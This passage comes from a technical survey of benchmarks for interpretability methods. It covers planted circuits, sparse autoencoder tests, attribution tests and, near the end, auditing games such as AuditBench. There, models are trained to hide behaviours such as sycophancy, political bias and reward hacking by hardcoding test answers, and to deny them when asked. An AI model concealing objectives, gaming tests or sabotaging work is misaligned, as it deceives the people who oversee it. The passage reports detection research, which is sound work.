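| 20 | Outside it (highest) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

On model 20, a researcher who used zero ablation would choose the wrong component. In at least half of the 16 models, at least one component outside the circuit changed some outputs when it was zeroed. Training stops these components from affecting the answer when their activations are resampled from another input, but they can still add a constant that later components rely on. Zero ablation removes this constant, while resampling leaves it in place.

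Training may leave a second gap because it swaps unmatched components one at a time. If two of them held the same information, the model could use either one, so swapping only one would not change the answer. When Gupta and colleagues ablated all the components outside the circuit together, accuracy fell a lot in some models, especially those that output a number. They attributed this to the strict scoring of numerical answers and the unusual activations that such a large ablation produces, but redundant components would also make accuracy fall.

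### Scoring a method against the answer

With a known circuit, researchers can score a discovery method on the edges it returns:

precision = (correct edges returned) / (all edges returned)

recall = (correct edges returned) / (all edges in the known circuit)

Precision and recall both depend on how many edges the method keeps. Most methods rank the edges, so researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no cut-off. AUROC is the probability that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. Suppose the circuit contains edges A and B, and a method ranks the edges A, C, B, D, E. Keeping the top two edges gives a precision and a recall of 0.5. There are six ways to pair a circuit edge with an edge from outside the circuit, and the circuit edge ranks higher in five of them, so AUROC is 0.83.

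AUROC can be misleadingly high when the circuit is a small part of the network. Suppose a network has 1,000 edges, 20 of them in the circuit, and a method ranks 98 wrong edges first and then all 20 correct ones. Its AUROC is 0.90, but its top 20 edges include none of the circuit.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by AUROC on their 16 main models. ACDC was significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts of the model to keep. An earlier comparison on a few tasks had not shown which of the two was better. ACDC also beat EAP, which relies on gradients, but was statistically indistinguishable from a version of EAP with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points. The choice of models may have influenced this ranking. Their gradients were very small, possibly because they were trained to perfect scores, and this would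 put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

Mueller and colleagues trained another network with a known IOI circuit for the MIB benchmark and got almost the opposite result. Exact edge patching measures the effect of resampling each edge separately, while EAP only estimates it. The table compares AUROC on the known circuit with CMD on the IOI task in two ordinary language models. CMD is the distance between a circuit's performance and the model's.

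| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact edge patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 by a narrow margin, but its AUROC on the known circuit is 0.28, worse than the random control's 0.44. A random ranking should average 0.5, so the control's score shows that chance has some effect here, but 0.28 is well below both figures. The ranking does contain information about the circuit, but it tends to place the circuit's edges below other edges, so reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.72.

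The two scores come from different networks, so they don't show a clean rank reversal. The method may suit GPT-2 but not the small network. Its CMD also varies greatly between GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, even with the same task and metric. To show that CMD ranks the wrong method higher, someone would have to compute both scores on the known-circuit network.

Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the method's uneven results. It is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures edges one at a time, which can miss their joint effects. The second reason can't explain why EAP does so much better on the known circuit, because EAP also treats each edge separately.

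### Explaining what the components do

Finding the right components doesn't show what each one does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of the InterpBench networks to build a benchmark for explanations of what components do. They traced each of the 163 circuit components back to a variable in the source program, then gave the component one of five role labels and a short description, such as "marks whether each letter is x". They left out the IOI task because language models may have been trained on descriptions of its circuit.

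An agent, a language model that can run code, receives the circuit and example inputs and outputs. For each component, it inspects the activations, proposes a role, and tests the proposal with an intervention. If the test fails, it tries again.

| Score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role label | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of description | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
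| Correct account of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

A component's type appears to make its role easier to guess. The circuits contain 120 MLPs and 43 attention heads. Three of the roles have exactly 120 components between them and the other two have 43, so MLPs and attention heads seem never to share a role. If so, always guessing the most common role for each type would be right for 104 of the 163 components without any experiment. That is 64%, only slightly below Qwen's 67%.

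An agent might also work out the whole task from the examples without looking inside the network, so the score for describing components is the most informative. No agent got above 0.59 on it. Two language models graded each description, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. These grades agreed well with human grades on a sample of 68 descriptions.

The stronger models usually formed reasonable initial hypotheses. The agents failed more often later, when they ran incomplete tests, made coding errors or left hypotheses unresolved.

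### When the answer depends on the ablation

Even in a compiled program, it can be unclear whether an edge belongs to the circuit. Miller and colleagues show this with the program that computes the share of "x". Information about the letters travels along three edges, from the input to the MLP, from the MLP to the attention head, and from the head to the output. Another edge runs directly from the input to the head. The head uses this edge only for the position of each letter, which it needs to average over the positions so far.

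This edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Zero ablation removes the positional information that the head uses to locate earlier positions. Resampling replaces the edge's value with one from another input, but the positional information is the same in every input, so the output doesn't change.

The ACDC paper had tested three discovery methods on this model. Its reference circuit included the positional edge, which is needed under zero ablation but not under resampling, and all three methods used or approximated resampling. A method that returned only the other three edges would have had a recall of 75%, even though those edges are the correct circuit under resampling. Miller and colleagues removed the positional edge from the reference and adapted all three methods to work on edges. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly, both for this model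 and for a program that reverses a sequence.

Perfect recovery isn't a great achievement in models this small. More importantly, part of the methods' apparent failure came from the reference circuits they were scored against. As with the IOI circuit, the correct reference depends on what counts as the task, in this case whether it includes keeping track of position. The InterpBench circuits have the same limitation, since they are correct when ablated activations are resampled but often not when they are set to zero.

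### One behaviour, many circuits

Even with one fixed ablation method, more than one circuit may be correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each part of the network with everything else removed and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer.

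They then looked for the logic gates that the neurons in each circuit could represent. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes "A or B" if activations above 0.2 count as "true", but "A and B" if the threshold is 0.6. Because of choices like this, the circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

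Starting from an algorithm didn't lead to a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two different algorithms for XOR and searched a network for neurons that could hold their variables. Both algorithms fitted the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and there were 159 ways to place them.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but using more than four did not reduce it further.

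These totals exaggerate the disagreement. A working circuit usually still works with an irrelevant component added, and each version counts separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so a wrong circuit has few chances to fail. But no network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal placement of an algorithm.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two circuits in GPT-2 that both do the indirect object identification (IOI) task but share few edges. They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the model's edges, and both preferred the correct name every time. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%, while random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Only 11 edges appeared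 in all 20 circuits found by repeated searches with the penalty.

They attribute this to the number of possible circuits. If edges add roughly independent amounts to the output, many different sets will have nearly the same total, just as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both make 5. The totals don't have to match exactly, because the model only has to rank one name above the other.

The overlap between circuits depends heavily on the test. Chen and colleagues mostly used zero ablation and only required the correct name to score higher than the wrong one. When they ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it checked attention heads, the resulting circuits shared 29% of their combined edges under resampling but only 4% under zero ablation. With another method, they found that the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% when the search only had to get the answer right, and 34% when it had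 to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Stricter tests therefore rule out some of the alternatives but still leave more than one circuit.

Chen and colleagues go further and argue that these circuits are all active when GPT-2 runs normally. Their smallest example gives some reason to doubt this. It has three edges, from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, and it scores the correct name above the wrong one 86.7% of the time. Only the head's value input, which determines what it copies, is connected. The inputs that determine where it attends are zero, so it probably averages over the whole sentence, in which the wrong name occurs twice and the correct name once. If the head lowered the score of each word it attended to, it would lower the wrong name's score more. This would solve the task, but differently from the intact model, in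 which attention depends on the words. A search over thousands of edges can assemble a working circuit that the model never uses in that form. Running the same search on a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters would show how easily this happens.

### What a benchmark has to fix

Several explanations of a model can all be right if they describe it at different levels of detail. For example, one might say that GPT-2 picks the name that occurs only once, and another might list the heads that direct attention away from the repeated name. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but they deliberately kept the level of detail and the question the same, so "A or B" and "A and B" are competing descriptions of one neuron.

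They also consider the more pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. This standard is reasonable if someone only wants to change a model's output. It is less helpful for predicting what the model will do with unfamiliar inputs or after further training, where two circuits that agree on every test sentence could give different answers.

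Different circuits may also share a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which partly reviews this evidence, notes that models reuse components across tasks. It gives the example of a subject–verb agreement circuit in Gemma 2B that is very similar in English and Spanish and relies on the same direction in both languages to represent whether the subject is singular or plural.

A benchmark therefore has to specify what would count as the same answer before anyone runs a method on it, starting with the inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task. Each circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Similarly, Chen and colleagues couldn't find a good IOI circuit without their three edges when they mixed sentences that put the subject first with sentences that put the indirect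 object first, but they could when they treated the two kinds separately.

The size of the components also matters. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs overlap so much that ablating one task's circuit damages an unrelated task about as badly. Circuits made of neurons are more specific to a task, but few of the neurons recur from one example to the next. Erramilli (2026) reports in *Mechanistic Tomography* that the measurements needed to recover the effects inside a Tracr model depend on which directions within a layer count as components.

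The benchmark also has to specify the replacement value, which outputs the circuit must match and how closely. It needs a rule for circuits that pass every test but differ from the planted one. Chen and colleagues object that existing benchmarks treat the planted circuit as the only correct answer. This criticism is fair when the task is to find any circuit that reproduces the behaviour, but weaker for InterpBench under resampling, because training discourages the other components from affecting the answer. A benchmark could accept any circuit that predicts the results of a fixed set of interventions as well as the planted one does, and separately report how much the two circuits overlap.

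## Planted features, shortcuts and behaviours

A planted circuit can test methods that pick out components. It is less useful for testing sparse autoencoders, which return directions, or attribution methods, which score parts of the input. Someone checking a model before release may only want to know whether it has a hidden tendency. Researchers have built planted tests for sparse autoencoders, attribution methods and checks for hidden tendencies.

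### Artificial activations with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe how to generate the artificial activations that Chanin later used to audit SAEBench's metrics. No language model is involved. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Draw 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions and push them slightly further apart. Each direction is one feature. So many directions have to overlap, and a feature's closest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 on average.
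2. Give each feature a rate. The most common is active in 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%.
3. Arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, with four children to each parent and three levels below the root. "Golden retriever" might come under "dog", and "dog" under "animal". The other 5,504 features stand alone.
4. For each sample, draw one random number per feature, with weak correlations between features. Switch a feature on if its number is above a threshold set by its rate.
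5. Switch off any child whose parent is off, and let at most one child of each parent stay on. (The thresholds allow for this, so the final rates stay close to the intended ones.)
6. Give each active feature a strength, typically between 4 and 5, and scale a child's strength with its parent's.
7. Add everything up.

The last step is

a = b + Σ c_i d_i

where d_i is the direction of feature i, c_i is its strength (zero if it is off) and b is a constant offset. About 34 features are active in a typical sample. An autoencoder sees only the sums. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend giving it 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect real autoencoders to be too small for their models as well.

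The direction score is the mean correlation coefficient from disentanglement research, with cosine similarity between directions in place of correlation. The activity score is the average F1 across latents, with each latent treated as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. A dictionary whose latents all tracked the same feature could get a perfect activity score, so the benchmark also counts how many different features the latents match.

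Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at several levels of sparsity. Matryoshka had the best direction and activity scores despite its poor reconstruction, and its activity score peaked at about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored similarly. Matching Pursuit, which repeatedly picks the latent that best fits what is still unexplained, had the best reconstruction but did badly on direction and activity. SAEBench had suggested the same reversal, but here the correct features are known, which shows that reconstruction was the misleading measure.

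They found a likely reason by changing the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. This lowered explained variance for every design except Matching Pursuit, whose explained variance rose while its direction and activity scores fell. Matching Pursuit seems to use chance overlaps to rebuild the activations from the wrong features.

Classifiers trained with the correct labels did much better than any autoencoder, with an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The information was therefore in the activations, but the autoencoders failed to separate it. The comparison slightly favours the classifiers, because each also had its own tuned threshold, while a latent counted as active whenever it was above zero.

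Every direction and activation in this benchmark is known exactly, but it is an assumption that a language model's activations are built in the same way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go. They estimate that their features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2 2B. They describe the benchmark as a minimum test, because a design that fails when the features are linear directions is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument is less convincing for Matching Pursuit, whose problem gets worse with overlap, because by their own calculation even ten trillion features in a model with 6,000 dimensions would overlap less than the planted features do.

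### Known concepts in trained networks

A trained network can also supply known concepts if its task has an exact state. For a language model trained on chess or Othello moves, the moves so far determine the whole board. A researcher can label each position with facts such as "there is a knight on f3" and check whether some latent is active exactly when the fact is true. Chanin cites a 2024 evaluation of this kind led by Adam Karvonen, who also led SAEBench.

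These activations come from real training, so nobody had to decide how the features combine. But the labels describe the board, and the network may represent it differently. Suppose an Othello model represents pieces as "mine" and "my opponent's" instead of black and white. An autoencoder latent for "my piece on d4" would then correctly capture a feature of the model, but as a detector of black pieces on d4 it would have a precision and recall of only about 0.5, because black is to move about half the time.

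In 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda built supervised dictionaries for the indirect object identification task as a comparison for autoencoders. In a supervised dictionary, the researcher chooses the attributes in advance, such as which name is repeated and which name comes first. A simple way to find a direction for each value of an attribute is to average the activations over sentences with that value and subtract the overall average.

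Such a dictionary can be tested by replacing the model's real activation with the sum of the right directions, which shouldn't make the answer worse, and by exchanging one direction for another, which should change the answer as expected. If it passes both tests, its attributes are at least good enough to control the model. Ideally, an autoencoder trained without labels should do about as well. Passing doesn't show that the dictionary is the only correct one, since the model might divide the same information into other attributes that would also pass.

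### Cues that decide the label

Researchers usually test attributions by planting a cue in the data that determines the correct label and checking whether the attribution highlights it. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, note that most such tests use images. Some of these tests, like CLEVR-XAI, are entirely synthetic, while others combine a relevant picture with an irrelevant one.

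Knowing which of two attributions should be larger is sometimes enough to test an attribution method. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) introduced a test called BAM that compares attributions between pairs of models and pairs of inputs. For example, two models might be trained on the same pictures, such as a dog pasted into a photograph of a bedroom, one to name the object and the other to name the room. The dog should count for more in the model that names objects, even though nobody can say exactly how much it should count in either. Yang found that some widely used methods were more likely than others to assign importance to features that didn't matter.

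Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, proposed altering a dataset so that the correct attribution follows from the alteration. They found faults in all three kinds of explanation they tested, including saliency maps. Zhou and Shah's test with inserted words uses the same idea. To see why it can work, suppose a researcher gives a set of photographs random labels, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then adds a small mark to every photograph labelled 1. Without the mark, no model can do better than 50% on new photographs. If a model uses the mark on a share s of them and guesses on the rest,

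accuracy = s + (1 − s)/2

An accuracy of 95% therefore means that it uses the mark on 90% of the photographs.

The argument fails when either of two cues would be enough to predict the label. *AttributionLab* (2023) gives an example in which objects at the centre and the edge of an image both indicated the label. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data but used only the objects at the edge. An attribution that correctly ignored the central objects would have been marked wrong if it were scored against the cues in the dataset.

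Researchers can check which cues a network uses by changing one cue at a time and seeing whether the output changes. This is another ablation, but the replacement value is easier to choose than usual. The researcher designed the cue, so they can draw the same picture with a different version of it, and the result still looks like the training data. *AttributionLab* designs the network as well as the data, so that the features the network uses are known from the start. As with compiled models, results on a designed network may not carry over to ordinary ones.

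Even when the correct effects are known, attribution methods can answer different questions about them. Koenen and Wright illustrate this with numerical data generated by the formula

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

X₁ averages 0 and X₂ averages 2. X₃ is spread evenly between −1 and 2, and X₄ is 1 in 40% of cases and otherwise 0. Take a case in which the four inputs are 1, 2, 1 and 1, and suppose that a network has learned the formula perfectly. The methods would give these attributions:

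| Method | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from the average input | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

X₂ has the largest attribution when the input is compared with zero, and none when it is compared with an average case. Both results are correct, because X₂ adds 2 to the prediction relative to zero but adds nothing relative to its average value.

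In their main experiments, Koenen and Wright trained networks on data with 12 inputs and repeated each simulation 200 times. They measured the correlation between each input's attributions and its true effects over 1,000 test cases. A correlation ignores constant shifts, so methods that differ only in their starting point can score equally well. After standard scaling of the data, most methods agreed closely. The main exception was plain gradients, whose correlations for continuous inputs varied around zero. This is expected from the formula, because the gradient of a linear effect is the same in every case and so can't track changes in the effect.

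In another experiment, only 10 of the 20 inputs had any effect, and each method had to identify them. Plain gradients now did this almost perfectly when the effects were linear. Integrated gradients starting from the average input had done nearly as well as Shapley-based methods on the correlation test, but had clear weaknesses here. It gives almost no credit to an important input whose value is near its average, so that input can rank below an irrelevant one. Whether plain gradients or integrated gradients ranks higher therefore depends on the test, even when the correct effects are known.

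These effects are also properties of the formula, and the network that an attribution describes may not have learned them accurately. Koenen and Wright expected networks to learn weak effects less well, in which case a faithful attribution would disagree with the formula. Their formulas have no interactions between inputs, so the experiments don't cover cases like the loan application in which two factors matter only together.

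### Finding a hidden behaviour

Researchers can also run an auditing game, in which they train a model to have a hidden tendency and ask others to find it. In a 2025 game, the model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways its developers didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

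People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the search were key to winning. But the company had used the game while developing the agent, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on other models.

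AuditBench extends the game to 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising only the work of Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in some models using example conversations and in others using 40,000 invented documents describing how the model behaves. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker method, which shows the model good answers, or a stronger one, which also penalises confessions. Before this training, the document models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation models on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

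The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also has one other tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. The auditor makes 16 attempts for each combination of tool and model.

Three of the tools get the model to write something other than an ordinary reply. Text completion makes it continue raw text, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. The agent can write the prompts for these tools itself, or a helper model can write up to 100 varied ones at a time. The agent can also read summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditor, has already held with the model. Honesty steering pushes the model's activations in a direction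 associated with honest answers.

| Tool added to chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of these three, without helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Five tools use the model's activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which reads next-word predictions from a middle layer. How much they helped depended on how the behaviour was planted. For document models with the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Honesty steering lowered that average because it did 11 points worse than chat alone; the other four tools averaged about 51%. For conversation models with the same training, the rate was about 34% with or without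 the tools. With the stronger concealment training, agents did slightly worse with the tools, by 3.5 points on document models and 3.8 on conversation models.

Interpretability tools made a large difference in some individual cases. One document model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, whose active latents included several about regulation, and in 14 with an activation oracle. Text completion and prefilling with the helper did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

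### Useful tools and faithful explanations

AuditBench measures how much a tool helps an investigator, and a faithful explanation may not help. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder tool returned highly relevant latents, such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Text completion had the highest success rate, although it doesn't explain anything about the model's internal workings.

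A tool's score also depends on how the tool is packaged. Text completion went from about 35% to 58% when a helper wrote the prompts, although the model did the same thing in both versions. In two-thirds of the attempts that offered the plain version, agents never used it. The low score for sparse autoencoders may likewise be due as much to Haiku as to the latents. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to narrow this gap.

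The researchers know which behaviour they trained into each model, and their tests confirm that each of the 56 models shows its behaviour more than the original Llama does. They don't know which features or components produce the behaviour, so the benchmark can't show whether an explanation of the mechanism is correct. The models may also have inherited other quirks from Llama, and an agent gets no credit for finding them.

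Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because an auditor might guess some of the behaviours, like flattery, about any chatbot. Running the agent on a copy of Llama that wasn't trained to have these behaviours would show how often guessing is enough. Including harmless models would also help, because false alarms would then count against the auditor. Anthropic did this in a later blind game, with three models trained to sabotage its work and two harmless ones.

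Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect from activations. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its representations, whereas a tendency that emerged during ordinary training could be more spread out. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. Agents had to predict how editing a prompt would change a model's response, and those with tools for reading activations did no better than those that only read the transcript. But this is a different task from discovering a behaviour, so the results aren't directly comparable with AuditBench's.

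### Whether planted structure favours the method

The main objection to planted tests is that they can bring back the circularity they were supposed to remove. SynthSAEBench generates activations as a sum of a few directions, which is also how a sparse autoencoder rebuilds them. Koenen and Wright's formulas add up separate effects, which suits methods that divide a prediction into contributions. A model that learned its behaviour from documents is easy to expose by having it write more documents. On AuditBench's document models, text completion with the helper found the behaviour in over 80% of attempts. On conversation models with the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

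This makes success on a planted test weaker evidence than failure. If an autoencoder can't recover features that are linear directions, the shape of the features doesn't explain the failure. But an autoencoder that recovers them may still fail on a model that stores information differently. For example, if a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, no single latent could match it, because a circle takes two dimensions.

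All five autoencoder designs share the assumption of linear sums, so it can't explain why one beats another, but other parts of the data's construction might. Two-thirds of SynthSAEBench's features belong to trees, which may suit Matryoshka because its nested dictionaries encourage the autoencoder to learn general concepts before specific ones. Korznikov and colleagues built their artificial data differently, and TopK recovered far more features in it than Matryoshka did. SynthSAEBench's comparison doesn't include TopK.

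The best reply is that researchers can change a planted assumption. They can make features more correlated in SynthSAEBench by changing one setting, which nobody can do in GPT-2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the overlap between features, their correlations, how often and how strongly they are active, and the depth of the trees. They report that Matryoshka kept its lead on the direction and activity scores, with one exception. When the strength of each feature varied a lot, the older design with a sparsity penalty had the best direction score.

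The same approach can test a metric. Chanin used variants of the artificial data to check how well spurious correlation removal (SCR) and sparse probing correlate with the direction score. The table gives the correlations.

| Artificial data | Trained autoencoders | SCR, 10 latents | Sparse probing, 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Strengths vary 2.5 times as much | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
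| Features active half as often | 5 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Features active 1.5 times as often | 5 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

Someone who tested SCR only on the data that gave 0.90 would have trusted it, though another reasonable version gave −0.10.

Chanin argues that the random choice of tasks can't explain such a large change. But a random ordering of five autoencoders has a correlation of −0.10 or lower nearly half the time and 0.90 or higher about 4% of the time, so a metric with a moderate correlation in every variant could produce much of this spread. The correlation for sparse probing, which Chanin recommends, changed just as much, from 0.00 to 1.00. Chanin attributes the 0.00 to an irregular relationship between direction score and sparsity in that variant, and doesn't count it against the metric.

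Probing looks better when the comparison also includes three deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one. Its correlation is then at least 0.58 in all four versions, while SCR's falls as low as 0.13. This is an easier test, since a metric can achieve much of its correlation by telling broken autoencoders from working ones.

Varying the data also corrected one of the audit's findings. On the standard data, probing scores for features that the autoencoders were too small to learn correlated only weakly with the autoencoders' quality (0.23, including the damaged and perfect autoencoders), which seemed reassuring. The correlation rose to 0.67 when strengths varied more and to 0.73 when features were active more often. Chanin concludes that the low correlation depended on how rarely those features were active in the standard data.

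All these versions still add up linear directions and keep the trees, so they don't test either assumption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add features that lie on curved surfaces, but point out that scoring an autoencoder on such features is difficult. The direction score, for example, assumes that each feature has a single direction to match.
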